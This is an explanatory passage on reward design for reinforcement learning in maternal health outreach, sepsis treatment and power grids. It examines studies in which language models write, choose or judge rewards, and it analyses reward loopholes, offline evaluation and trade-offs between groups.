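The instruction "Favour low-income and older mothers" contains two objectives. They can conflict because the number of calls is fixed, and a call to a poor young woman does not help an older woman with more money. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) found that the Decision-Language Model dealt with such conflicts unpredictably.

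Sometimes the system chose a reward that gave one group almost all the benefit. In other cases, it chose a *dominated* reward, meaning that another candidate would have been at least as good for both groups and better for one. Some choices harmed one of the groups named in the request. Groups that the request didn't name could also lose. When the researchers asked the system to favour low-income women, highly educated women became less engaged, and the planner would have had no warning.

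An alternative, the Social Choice Language Model, takes the final decision away from the language model. The language model still writes the 20 candidates, but a separate program called the adjudicator scores each one on every objective. For "favour low-income mothers", the adjudicator first obtains a reward for that objective alone. It then simulates the calls that would result from each candidate and measures how much of this reward they earn, compared with the calls under the fixed reward.

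The adjudicator combines the scores with a *welfare function*, a rule for weighing the interests of different groups. The user chooses the rule. Suppose the scores of two candidates, X and Y, are the percentage gains for each group:

| | Candidate X | Candidate Y |
|---|---|---|
| Gain for low-income mothers | 20 | 9 |
| Gain for older mothers | 2 | 8 |
| **Sum** | **22** | 17 |
| **Minimum** | 2 | **8** |
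| **Product** | 40 | **72** |

The sum favours X, which has the larger total gain. The minimum depends only on the group that gains least, so it favours Y. The product also favours Y here because it rewards balance as well as a large total. A third candidate with gains of 8 and 1 would lose under all three rules because Y is better for both groups, but a language model that picks a winner by reading long lists of percentages could still choose that candidate.

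A planner doesn't need to understand reinforcement learning to choose between these rules. They need to decide whether it would be acceptable for nearly all the benefit to go to one group. That is still a hard ethical question, but a health organisation is better placed to answer it than a programmer.

Users can also add an objective that protects groups the request doesn't mention, for example by keeping the distribution of benefit across education levels unchanged. The adjudicator then measures how much of the benefit has moved between levels, and how far. Another optional objective protects total engagement, which could fall if calls barely help the favoured women.

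Verma and colleagues tested their system in simulations with 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week. ARMMAN's records contained too few calls for a good estimate of their effects, so the researchers partly made the effects up. The table combines results for 18 requests, 12 of which named two groups. The gains are percentages, and when a request named two groups, their gains are added together.

| Method | Gain for favoured groups | Unintended shift (lower is better) |
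|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | 6.8 | 0.302 |
| The same, with a written request to avoid shifts | −0.3 | 0.276 |
| Social Choice Language Model, using the sum | 13.1 | 0.316 |
| The same, with an objective to avoid shifts | 15.4 | 0.099 |

The separate adjudicator roughly doubled the gain for the favoured groups, but it shifted benefits between other groups as much as the older Decision-Language Model did until the researchers added an objective to prevent this. A planner would have to know about the problem and request that objective. Adding the same request to the Decision-Language Model's prompt eliminated the gain and barely reduced the shift. With the adjudicator, the favoured groups' gain rose from 13.1 to 15.4 after the objective was added, but this may be chance, since a restriction would not normally improve the original objective.

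When a request named two groups, the system beat the older one on both the total gain and the smaller of the two gains, whichever welfare function it used. A faster version, in which a language model rates each candidate from 1 to 5, performed worse but still beat the older system.

The researchers also prove a limit on the harm from inaccurate scores. If every score is between 90% and 111% of its true value, the welfare of the chosen candidate is at most 19% below that of the best one. This guarantee covers only the choice among the 20 candidates, so if all of them are poor, the adjudicator will still choose a poor one.

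No health worker chose a welfare function or judged the results. To measure success, the researchers assumed that "low income" meant the lowest income level and "old" meant the highest age level. They found similar results with broader definitions.

*VORTEX* (2025) also tries to protect the programme's original purpose, by using a language model to add shaping to the reward for the existing task. In its simulation of ARMMAN, health workers could call half of the 800 mothers each week. In ARMMAN's second trial they called a tenth of each group per week, so the simulated planner faced much easier choices. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026), which uses language models to plan where to build clinics, warns that optimising only the preferences in a prompt can distort the underlying task. It adds that even when shaping preserves the original goal, the need to turn every piece of expert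 advice into a numerical reward remains a bottleneck.

### A smaller model that an organisation can run itself

Non-profits may be unable to send sensitive data to a commercial language model, and running many simulations for every request is slow. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a small open model, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, to write the rewards in a single attempt.

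The researchers began with 190 planning requests and had a commercial language model write 20 candidate rewards for each. They simulated the calls under every candidate, and the same model then compared 50 pairs per request, judging each pair ten times. This gave 9,500 comparisons for training the small model. No health worker supplied labels because the researchers considered human labels too expensive.

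The method, DPO-PRO, gives less weight to comparisons on which the judge was divided. If *q* is the share of votes for one candidate, training allows the true share to lie anywhere in the range

$$q \pm \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}$$

and uses whichever end of the range is worse for the model. The setting ρ controls the width of the range. With ρ = 0.1 and a vote of seven to three, the range is from 0.56 to 0.84. If the small model already leans towards the winner, training uses 0.56, which is close to a tie, so the model learns not to be too confident. A vote of ten to nil stays at 1.

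In simulations, the best version earned an average of 5,797 under the true rewards, compared with 5,465 for ordinary training on the same comparisons and 6,073 for the Decision-Language Model with a newer version of Gemini. Its average rose to 5,905 when the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the labels. They suspect that the labels were already unreliable and that the extra noise kept the model from fitting their errors.

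The small model takes the same time to write a reward however many mothers there are, because it doesn't run a simulation. This also means the planner sees no forecast of which groups will benefit unless someone runs a simulation separately.

One generated reward shows why a forecast would help. The request was to favour young and elderly women, but the reward gave a bonus of 3 to women in the two youngest age bands or the oldest one, and a separate bonus of 2 to women with little education. Kim and colleagues point out that low education can be an indirect sign of youth, but the program already had the women's ages. They present this reward as the more cautious of two examples. The other, from ordinary training, also added a bonus for low income.

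### Use in the field

No published report describes ARMMAN using any of these language-based systems to schedule real calls. Behari and colleagues state that their system had "no actual deployment", and the later studies on ARMMAN's data were also simulations. Verma and colleagues' April 2026 account covers the whole five-year project, which ended in summer 2025. It mentions steering by language model only as follow-up research, and all its field results come from the fixed reward. Behari and colleagues call for field tests and ethics board approval before any real use. They also call for tests in Indian languages, because all their requests were in English.

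### Who sets the priorities

If changing the reward takes only a sentence, an organisation has to decide who may write that sentence. Verma and colleagues want grassroots health workers to write it, while Behari and colleagues mostly discuss public health experts. Two health workers could easily make conflicting requests about the same pool of calls. The Social Choice Language Model could in principle treat each person's request as a separate objective, but its designers leave this for future work.

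A harmless-looking request can also favour one community over another. ARMMAN doesn't collect data on caste or religion, but it does record language, which Behari and colleagues call an important indicator of ethnicity in the region. One of their requests favoured Hindi speakers, and another favoured middle-aged Marathi speakers. As a safeguard, the researchers intend the system only for calls on top of the normal service. Every woman would still receive the weekly messages and could ask for a call free of charge.

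Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argue in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* that specifying a reward "often amounts to a decision of public policy". They propose that organisations publish a Reward Report, which records what a system optimises, which other measures its designers considered and why they made their choices. The organisation would update the report as it learned how the system behaved. The intended readers include regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups. A template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also covers who is responsible for the system, how to contact them, how long the reward will be in use and why a simpler rule written by hand would not do.

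For ARMMAN, such a report could include the planner's original sentence, the reward code, the welfare function, the forecast for each group, and the name of whoever approved them. It would also show how the code expressed "slightly". A women's group that considered a ratio of 21 to 1 unfair would then have a specific number to challenge and a person to contact.

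## Rewards for treating sepsis

Researchers who apply reinforcement learning in intensive care work almost entirely from past records, because a badly chosen dose can kill. ARMMAN could run trials with thousands of women because making the wrong phone call does little harm.

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, but they also have to keep the patient's blood pressure up with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much fluid can fill the lungs or harm the kidneys even if it restores blood pressure, so a dose that helps at first can harm the patient later.

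*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a common setup. It divides 20,092 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, into four-hour steps. The state consists of 42 measurements and facts about the patient. Each action combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, which gives 25 possible actions. A third of the patients died within 90 days.

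Survival is the obvious reward, but it comes only once, after a dozen or more decisions. It is also a noisy measure of their quality, because a strong patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite excellent treatment.

A good simulator would let researchers try out different doses, but nobody has one they can trust. Wu and colleagues trained a model on the records to predict how a patient will respond. In one of their examples, the model predicts that a 76-year-old man will produce 56 millilitres of urine over the next four hours with a low level of fluid, 1,719 with a medium level and 679 with a very high one. Later in the same example, the simulated patient has an impossible liver enzyme reading of −10.7.

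### Judging a policy without using it

*Offline evaluation* estimates how well a new policy would have done, using records of patients whom clinicians treated in their own way. The usual method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen. Each patient's weight is

$$\rho = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{clinician}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

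The numerator is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded dose at step *t*, and the denominator is the probability that a clinician would. The estimate is the average return of the recorded patients, calculated with these weights.

The weights multiply across steps, so they quickly become extreme. If the new policy is twice as likely as a clinician to choose the recorded dose at each of 12 steps, the patient's weight is 2<sup>12</sup>, so that patient counts as much as 4,096 patients for whom the two are equally likely. If the new policy picks a single dose at each step, one disagreement reduces the weight to zero. If such a policy agreed with clinicians 28% of the time, independently at each step, it would fully match about one 12-step record in 4.3 million.

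Other estimators add a learned prediction of returns to compensate for the shortage of matching patients, but their accuracy depends on that prediction. Wu and colleagues evaluated two older sepsis policies, the AI Clinician (from 2018) and DDQN, on the same 725 patient records. Importance sampling gave values of 9.94 for the AI Clinician and 6.19 for DDQN. An estimator that adds a learned prediction reversed the order, with 5.98 for the AI Clinician and 8.69 for DDQN.

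Even a perfect estimate would measure only the specified reward, so it could not show that the reward was wrong. Hospital records also omit some of what doctors see at the bedside, so if doctors give the highest doses to patients who look as if they are dying, high doses will appear more dangerous than they are.

### A common reward, worked through

To give the learner more feedback than survival alone, many researchers add a reward for each step. Wu and colleagues use one that follows a design from 2017:

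$$r = -0.025\,U - 0.125\,\Delta\text{SOFA} - 2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate})$$

SOFA, a standard score for organ failure, rates six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (failing), so the total runs from 0 to 24. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, and Δ means the change over the step. *U* is 1 if the SOFA score is above zero and hasn't changed, and 0 otherwise. At the end, the reward is +15 for survival and −15 for death. Wu and colleagues also subtract 10 points for breaking treatment guidelines.

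They print the readings of one real patient, which are enough to calculate the reward for each step. Here are three of them:

| Step | SOFA score | Lactate (mmol/L) | SOFA term | Lactate term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 → 9 | 3.9 → 3.3 | +0.125 | +1.07 | **+1.20** |
| Third | 8 → 6 | 3.1 → 3.1 | +0.25 | 0 | **+0.25** |
| Fifth | 6 → 8 | 3.1 → 1.5 | −0.25 | +1.84 | **+1.59** |

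The fifth step earns the highest reward, although the patient's organ failure worsened by two points. The third step, in which organ failure improved by two points, earns the lowest.

A rise of *x* in lactate lowers the reward as much as one point of organ failure when 2 tanh(*x*) = 0.125, which gives *x* = 0.063. The printed readings have one decimal place, so the smallest rise they can show is 0.1. That lowers the reward by 0.20, as much as 1.6 points of organ failure.

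The other terms are easier to judge when converted into chances of survival. Thirty points separate survival from death, so a point of organ failure is worth 0.4 percentage points of survival chance, and this patient's drop in lactate in the fifth step is worth about six. An intensive-care doctor might well accept that falling lactate is a good sign, but is very unlikely to agree that a change in lactate too small to appear on the chart matters as much as a failing organ getting a point worse.

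Gaps in the records add to the problem. Wu and colleagues fill a missing laboratory value with the last one available, so the patient's three consecutive lactate readings of 3.1 may come from a single test. If so, the lactate may have been falling for 12 hours, but the reward credits the whole improvement to the four hours in which the next result arrived.

The tanh function, which keeps the lactate term between −2 and 2, creates a loophole. If lactate rises by 2 in one step, the penalty is 1.93. If it then falls by 0.5 in each of the next four steps, the reward is 0.92 each time, or 3.70 in total. Lactate is then back at its starting level, but the total reward is 1.77 higher than if it had never changed.

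The loophole shows that the step rewards can change which policy is best, so they can't be defended as mere shaping. In Wu and colleagues' example with the 76-year-old, who was not in shock, their trained model chose the highest level of fluid. Its stated reason was the predicted fall in lactate from 2.6 to 1.3, which would earn 1.72 points. The fall predicted with a low level of fluid would have earned 0.58. The reward would encourage the model's choice, although one case can't prove that it caused that choice.

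*medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula and describes its weights as constants that clinicians set. A clinician who picks the three weights may never notice the trade-off they imply. Asking the clinician a question about two patients, as in Shi and Knox's procedure, would make the trade-off explicit.

*TECM* (2025) replaces the SOFA score's sudden steps with smooth curves, because the original score misses many changes in a patient's health. For example, platelet counts of 149 and 101 get the same score, while 99 gets a worse one. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also builds its sepsis reward on a smoothed score. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) takes lactate out of the reward and sets a safety limit on it instead. Clinicians then have to say which lactate level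 is dangerous, which is more familiar to them than deciding how many points of organ failure a unit of lactate is worth.

### Shaping that can't change the best policy

There is a way to reward progress without opening loopholes. The designer chooses a *potential function* Φ, which gives every state a number for how promising it is, and adds this term to the reward at each step:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

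Here *s* is the state before the step, *s*′ is the state after it and γ is the discount factor. If the potential is minus the lactate level and γ is 1, then for the patient whose lactate jumps by 2 and slowly returns, the jump gives a reward of −2 and each of the four falls gives 0.5, for a total of zero.

The same cancellation happens with any potential. Over a trajectory of *T* steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to

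$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The first state is the same whichever policy takes over. If the designer also sets the potential of every final state to zero, the shaping adds the same amount, −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>), to the return of every policy. The policy that was best without shaping is therefore still best with it. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999.

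Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, have a language model write rewards of this form for intensive care. Their system, medR, works in three stages:

1. The language model receives statistics about each measurement, such as how often it is missing and how strongly it correlates with death. It selects the most important ones by repeated voting, and clinicians check the selection and the reasons. For sepsis it chose the SOFA score, lactate, urine output, blood pressure, heart rate and base excess, a measure of acidity.
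2. The language model writes 20 candidate rewards. Each has a potential that is high when the measurements are healthy ("survival") and recent ("confidence"), and a penalty for larger doses ("competence").
3. The system scores the candidates against past records and picks the one with the best balance between the three aims.

The third stage trains no policies, so the search is far cheaper than Eureka's.

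medR borrows the form of potential-based shaping but not its guarantee. The theorem protects a goal that some other reward has already stated, and medR has no other reward. Xu and colleagues leave survival out on purpose, and they point out that the penalty for doses changes the best policy. What remains is an instruction to end with healthy readings and use few drugs on the way.

The balance between those two wishes then matters a great deal, and it is badly off in a sample of the generated code. The potential is at most 1 and halves every 48 hours, and γ is 0.99 per hour. After 72 hours, perfect readings are worth 0.99<sup>72</sup> × 0.5<sup>1.5</sup>, or 0.17. Each hour of the lowest dose of either drug subtracts 0.0625, so three hours subtract 0.19. The reward is therefore higher for leaving a patient untreated for three days than for curing them with three hours of the lowest dose.

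The printed code leaves one variable undefined, so Xu and colleagues must have run a different version, which may have differed in this respect too. Their learning algorithm also keeps to doses that clinicians commonly gave in similar situations, which could hide such a fault.

The confidence part can also reward taking a blood sample even if the result is unchanged, because the potential drops as a test result gets older and recovers when a new one arrives.

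### medR's results

Xu and colleagues trained sepsis policies on records of 7,501 patients, using several kinds of reward. The table gives each policy's estimated value and how often its doses matched those clinicians gave to patients who survived.

| Reward used in training | Estimated value | Agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| None (the clinicians' own treatment) | −54.5 | – |
| Survival or death only | −45.3 | 25.4% |
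| SOFA score only | −13.1 | 27.5% |
| Hand-written steps plus survival | −17.7 | 27.5% |
| Code that GPT-5 wrote in one attempt | −28.7 | 27.6% |
| Code that Qwen3-Max wrote in one attempt | −15.2 | 27.6% |
| Language model's own ratings of each step | −17.9 | 24.8% |
| medR with GPT-4 | −12.4 | 27.7% |

The medR paper reports that its policy's value is 77.3% higher than the clinicians'. All the values were calculated with a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, so that the policies could be compared on one scale. The comparison therefore shows that medR's policy scores higher than the clinicians' decisions under DeepSeek-R1's reward, but not that more patients would live.

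By the same measure, medR barely beat the reward that uses only the SOFA score, and the margins of error overlap. Training on survival alone clearly did worst, which supports rewarding intermediate steps. medR also beat the alternatives on a second task, setting ventilators, but the estimates for a third task, dosing dialysis, were too uncertain to rank it against them.

The row for the language model's own ratings comes from a test of whether such a model can serve as the reward directly. Xu and colleagues showed the model a patient's whole course and outcome, and asked it to divide 15 points (−15 if the patient died) among the steps that mattered most. They conclude that the model recognises abnormal readings but fails at *credit assignment*, working out which earlier decisions led to the outcome.

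The paper's main evidence is that these policies agreed less often with clinicians. For dialysis, agreement was 50.6%, compared with 66.4% for medR. But the ratings came from a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, while medR used GPT-4. When medR used the same small model, it reached 53.8%, and the difference from 50.6% is well within the margin of error. On the ventilator task, the direct ratings produced the second-best value after medR. The test gives reason to doubt small models in this role but doesn't show how well a strong one would do.

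Any judge, human or machine, is prone to *hindsight bias* when it knows the outcome. If a patient died, a reader of the chart will tend to find mistakes, even in decisions that were sensible at the time. Xu and colleagues argue that a reward should use only information available when the doctor made the decision, and medR's formula does. But outcomes still affect how medR builds the formula, because it selects measurements by their correlation with death and prefers candidate rewards that correlate with survival. This is a milder form of hindsight bias, since it depends on averages over many patients instead of a verdict on each one.

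The formula for that second check also has a flaw. As printed, it gives a patient credit for each hour in which the SOFA score is within two points of its value on admission, so a large improvement earns no more credit than a large decline.

### Learning from discharge summaries

When a patient leaves hospital or dies, a doctor writes a summary of what happened. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, use these summaries to learn a reward without asking clinicians for new judgements. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, reads each summary and scores the course of treatment:

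| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Death after a sudden decline that doctors might have been able to change |
| 2 | Death after a long or largely irreversible illness |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting damage, or close to death |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

The model also rates from 0 to 1 how much the summary reveals about sepsis treatment. The researchers then pair patients with different scores and fit a neural network with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, so that the better course gets the higher return. They weight each pair by the difference between its scores multiplied by both ratings, so pairs count for more if their scores are far apart and both summaries are informative. A pair with scores of 5 and 2 and ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 has a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16, while a pair with scores of 5 and 4 and two ratings of 0.5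 has a weight of 0.25.

Once trained, the network calculates a reward for each four-hour step from the patient's measurements and doses, and no longer needs the summaries. Tan and colleagues trained and tested it on 25,370 intensive-care stays.

To check the scores, three clinicians read 150 summaries. *Weighted kappa* measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and it penalises large differences most. It was 0.910 between the language model and the clinicians, and 0.917 among the clinicians. The model gave exactly the same score as a clinician 72% of the time, and two clinicians matched 74% of the time.

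The model evidently reads summaries about as well as a doctor. Part of the high kappa comes from an easy distinction, though, because each summary records whether the patient died. The three clinicians were members of the research team. They judged the scores and the relevance ratings, but not whether the resulting reward made sense for particular doses.

The next table shows how a patient's total reward correlates with their outcomes. "Days without support" counts the days in the first week that a patient was alive without vasopressors, a ventilator or dialysis. The discharge score is highest for patients who went home.

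| Reward | Death | Days without support | Discharge score | Vasopressor use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from summaries | −0.57 | 0.48 | 0.59 | −0.30 |
| Survival only | −0.64 | 0.38 | 0.41 | −0.15 |
| SOFA and lactate, plus survival | −0.63 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| Learned from shuffled scores | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.12 |

For the last row, Tan and colleagues randomly reassigned the same scores among patients and repeated the training. The correlations almost disappeared, so they must come from the summaries and not from the method alone.

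But the summaries include many of these outcomes. The language model's instructions even include guidance on interpreting a discharge to a patient's home, a nursing facility or a hospice, so a correlation with the discharge score is to be expected. A test on 4,404 patients in the Amsterdam database provides stronger evidence. The researchers trained a version of the reward on measurements that both databases contain and applied it to these patients without using any Dutch summaries. It correlated at 0.74 with days without support, compared with 0.68 for survival only.

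This method builds in hindsight because the doctor who writes a summary knows the patient's outcome. Training on many patients removes some of the effect. Suppose two patients have identical readings and receive identical doses, and one later dies of an unrelated blood clot. The network has to give both the same reward for that step, so the effects of bad luck tend to average out.

If the 48 recorded variables miss differences in how ill patients were, those differences do not average out. The learned reward penalises high doses in patients with mild organ failure. The doses may have harmed these patients, or doctors may have given high doses to people who were sicker than their readings showed. medR penalises large doses by design, whereas this network may have learned a similar penalty from doctors' habits.

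### Agreement with a policy as evidence

Tan and colleagues argue that importance sampling can't fairly compare policies trained on different rewards, because it needs one reward to measure them all. Instead, they calculated how far each policy's doses were from those clinicians gave, and checked whether patients did worse when the gap was larger. They adjusted for age, other illnesses and how sick the patient was at the start.

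For the policy learned from summaries, a gap one standard deviation larger was associated with 0.84 fewer days without support and 7.8 more hours in shock. For the policy trained on survival, it was associated with 0.62 fewer days and 5.1 more hours. The association with deaths was about equally strong for both policies.

Tan and colleagues included a policy that picks doses at random, and they describe its results as weak or inconsistent. Yet a larger gap between the doses given and the random ones was associated with 4.2 *fewer* hours in shock, with a margin of error of less than an hour. Random advice has no merit, so this figure must reflect which patients happened to receive doses far from it. Many of them probably needed little treatment, since random doses are usually much higher than none. The same kind of effect could account for a good part of the 7.8 hours. The researchers say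 that their results show associations, not causes.

### When to start a second drug

The sepsis study that has come closest to medical practice addresses the narrower question of when to add a second vasopressor. Patients in septic shock usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors can then add vasopressin. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as OVISS and published in *JAMA*, used reinforcement learning to find a rule for this decision. The study covered 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. The model learned from 3,608 of them, all from five Californian hospitals, according to a summary by the European intensive-care society (ESICM, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, 2025).

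A doctor can understand the resulting advice without knowing anything about rewards. According to the physician Lesnick's summary, the rule would give vasopressin to 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. The rule would start the drug after a median of four hours of shock instead of five, and at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37.

The rule's expected reward was 31 points higher than that of the clinicians' decisions, but a difference in reward points is hard to interpret clinically. The researchers therefore also looked at deaths in hospital. The odds of dying were 19% lower for patients whose treatment resembled what the rule recommended (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%).

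This study again compares patients who happened to receive different treatment. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide that helps clinicians interpret such studies, advises caution because the benefit is larger than earlier research suggests. Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs suggest a risk of death about 5% lower, with an uncertainty range that includes no benefit. The guide adds that some studies do support the idea that timing matters. Lesnick found the results interesting but not yet a reason to change practice. The intensive-care specialist Natalie Achamallah told CHEST Physician that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

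HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* reports that the OVISS researchers plan to try the model in real clinical settings. The question is narrow enough that an ordinary trial can also test part of the answer. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a trial that randomly assigns hospitals to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of either 0.1 or 0.4, and later switches them to the other threshold. Doctors can depart from the assigned threshold when a patient needs it. Because the trial compares two fixed thresholds, even a clear result would not show whether a rule that adapts to each patient works better.

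## Rewards for buildings and power grids

Engineers can test a decision in a simulator before anyone acts on it, which intensive-care doctors can't do. Much of what engineers care about also has a price or a physical limit. Electricity costs a known amount per kilowatt-hour, generating it releases a measurable amount of carbon dioxide, and a power line overheats above a certain current. Most energy rewards combine terms like these with penalties for discomfort and for breaking safety limits. As with the office heating, the hard part is deciding how much each term should count relative to the others.

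### Batteries in 17 homes

Nweye, Sankaranarayanan and Nagy (2023), in *MERLIN*, trained policies to run home batteries in a simulated copy of 17 houses with solar panels in Fontana, California. Every hour, each house's policy decides how much to charge or discharge the battery. The reward is

$$r = -\big(1 + \text{sign}(C) \times B\big) \times \big|\,w_1 C^{e_1} + w_2 G^{e_2}\big|$$

*C* is the cost of the electricity that the house takes from the grid in that hour, and it is negative when the house exports power. *G* is the carbon emitted to generate that electricity, and *B* is the battery's charge, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). With only the cost term switched on, the formula gives:

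| What the house does in one hour | Battery | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buys $0.50 of electricity | 80% full | −0.90 |
| Buys $0.50 of electricity | Empty | −0.50 |
| Exports $0.50 of electricity | 20% full | −0.40 |
| Exports $0.50 of electricity | Full | 0 |

The reward therefore encourages a house to use stored power before buying more, and to store spare solar power before exporting it.

Nweye and colleagues chose the weights and exponents with a *grid search*, which tries every combination from a list. They tested each combination three times on six of the houses and kept the one that gave the lowest costs and emissions. In that combination, both exponents were 1, the weight on cost was 1 and the weight on carbon was 0. Compared with having no batteries, it lowered costs by 22% and emissions by 13.5%. The reward that reduced emissions most therefore had no carbon term, probably because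 buying less electricity lowers both the bill and the emissions.

The search still needed a task score. Nweye and colleagues looked at costs, emissions and the plain average of the two, which treats a 1% cut in the bill as equal to a 1% cut in emissions.

The part of the formula that Nweye and colleagues did not tune may have caused a problem in one house, whose solar panels produced nothing. In the week that the paper shows, the house's policy kept the battery empty, and over the year the house paid as much as it would have without a battery. Nweye and colleagues call this behaviour conservative, but the house could have saved money by charging the battery in the cheaper hours, since electricity cost about two and a half times as much on weekday evenings as during the rest of the day. The reward gives an extra penalty for buying electricity while the battery holds some charge, and a house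 without solar power can only charge its battery with bought electricity.

The reward has no term for comfort. The simulator always meets each home's recorded demand for power, whatever the battery does, so nobody had to choose a weight for discomfort. But the policy also can't save money by letting a room cool slightly.

### Different rewards for the same grid

Since 2019, the French grid operator RTE has run competitions in which programs keep a simulated transmission grid working, mostly by switching lines on and off and changing how lines connect inside substations. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) reviews 22 solutions to this task. All are meant to avoid blackouts, but their designers chose quite different rewards.

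Suppose a grid has four lines, and an operator can choose between two ways of connecting them. In plan X, one line carries 90% of the current it can safely take and the other three carry 20%. In plan Y, all four carry 60%. Three of the rewards in the survey would score these plans as follows:

| Reward for one step | Plan X | Plan Y | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity: 1 − load², added up over all lines | 3.07 | 2.56 | X |
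| Busiest line: 2 − its load | 1.1 | 1.4 | Y |
| Survival: 1 for every step without a blackout | 1 | 1 | tie |

A grid operator might prefer Y because no line is near its limit, or X because three lines have plenty of spare capacity if another line fails. Choosing a reward formula also means choosing between these preferences, which a programmer who enters a competition may not realise.

The designers also disagreed about how heavily to penalize a blackout. Two solutions combine the busiest-line reward with a penalty of 300 points for a blackout and a bonus of 500 for completing the run. Two others use the same reward with a penalty of only 10, and one of these two also adds 4 points whenever the policy does nothing. Because the busiest-line reward can never exceed 2, this 4-point bonus means that leaving an overloaded line alone usually earns more at that step than fixing it. The policy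 therefore has to learn when to act from the later consequences.

Some designers did not state their reward. Van der Sar and colleagues worked out what they could from published code and left a solution out of their comparison of rewards if they couldn't determine its reward. According to the slides for one solution, its designers never let the reward fall below −10, to avoid "fear", but the code has no such limit.

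### A language model that writes safety penalties

*RL2* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) automated one part of the reward for running a distribution network, the local grid that delivers power to homes and businesses. The operator controls diesel generators, solar panels and batteries, and wants to keep costs low. Cost is easy to turn into a reward, but the operator also has to keep the voltage within 5% of its normal value and the power in each line below its capacity, and these limits need penalties.

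A penalty can count the violations, grow in proportion to their size, or grow with the square of their size, and each version needs a weight. If the penalty is too weak, the policy accepts violations to save money. Yang and colleagues argue that choosing a penalty takes expertise in both reinforcement learning and power systems, which many new network operators don't have. Their system follows a loop much like Eureka's, but with one candidate per round:

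1. A language model, Alibaba's Qwen-Max, reads a description of the network and its limits. It writes one penalty function for voltage and one for line power.
2. The system checks that the code runs and that larger violations get larger penalties.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the cost plus the penalties.
4. The system tests the policy on a typical day, divided into 96 steps of 15 minutes. It labels the penalties "good" or "bad" depending on whether the number of violations stays below a threshold.
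5. The language model receives this label, the cost and the violation rates, and revises the penalties.

The first penalties were usually too weak. The language model then tried various forms until one clearly reduced the violations, and after that it mainly adjusted the numbers. In Yang and colleagues' example, it settled on a piecewise polynomial, which uses different formulas for different ranges of voltage.

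They tested the system on two standard model networks, one with 33 connection points and the other with 69. The table shows averages over five runs. The conventional optimiser is a program that calculates the cheapest way to run the network within its limits.

| Network and method | Operating cost | Voltages outside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 33 points, first penalties | 15.04 | 8.5% |
| 33 points, final penalties | 15.12 | 0.14% |
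| 33 points, conventional optimiser | 11.83 | 0% |
| 69 points, first penalties | 25.73 | 4.5% |
| 69 points, final penalties | 30.38 | 0.11% |
| 69 points, conventional optimiser | 24.11 | 0% |

On the smaller network, the revisions cut the number of voltages outside the limits from about 270 a day to about four, at almost no extra cost. On the larger one, they cut it from about 300 to about seven, but the cost rose by 18%, more than the "little higher" cost that Yang and colleagues describe.

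These results show that the language model can improve its own first attempt, but the experiment included no penalties written by people, so it doesn't show whether the model writes better penalties than a specialist. Yang and colleagues mention algorithms that adjust the weight of a penalty automatically during training, but they did not test any. They measured the final results on the same typical day that had guided the revisions, so the penalties may suit that day unusually well.

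The optimiser was much better on both measures. The final policies cost 28% more than the optimiser on the smaller network and 26% more on the larger one, and they still broke the voltage limits occasionally. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the optimiser presumably had data on the whole day's demand and sunshine in advance. Yang and colleagues treat the optimiser's result as a theoretical best. They prefer reinforcement learning because an optimiser needs a detailed model of the network and has to recalculate as conditions change, while a trained policy responds to measurements immediately. But their method needs a detailed model too, because they trained their policies in a simulator that calculates the flow of power through the network.

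No network operator took part. An operator using the system would not have to write a penalty function, but would still have to supply the simulator, the limits, the weight on cost and the number of violations to tolerate.

### Correcting actions instead of the reward

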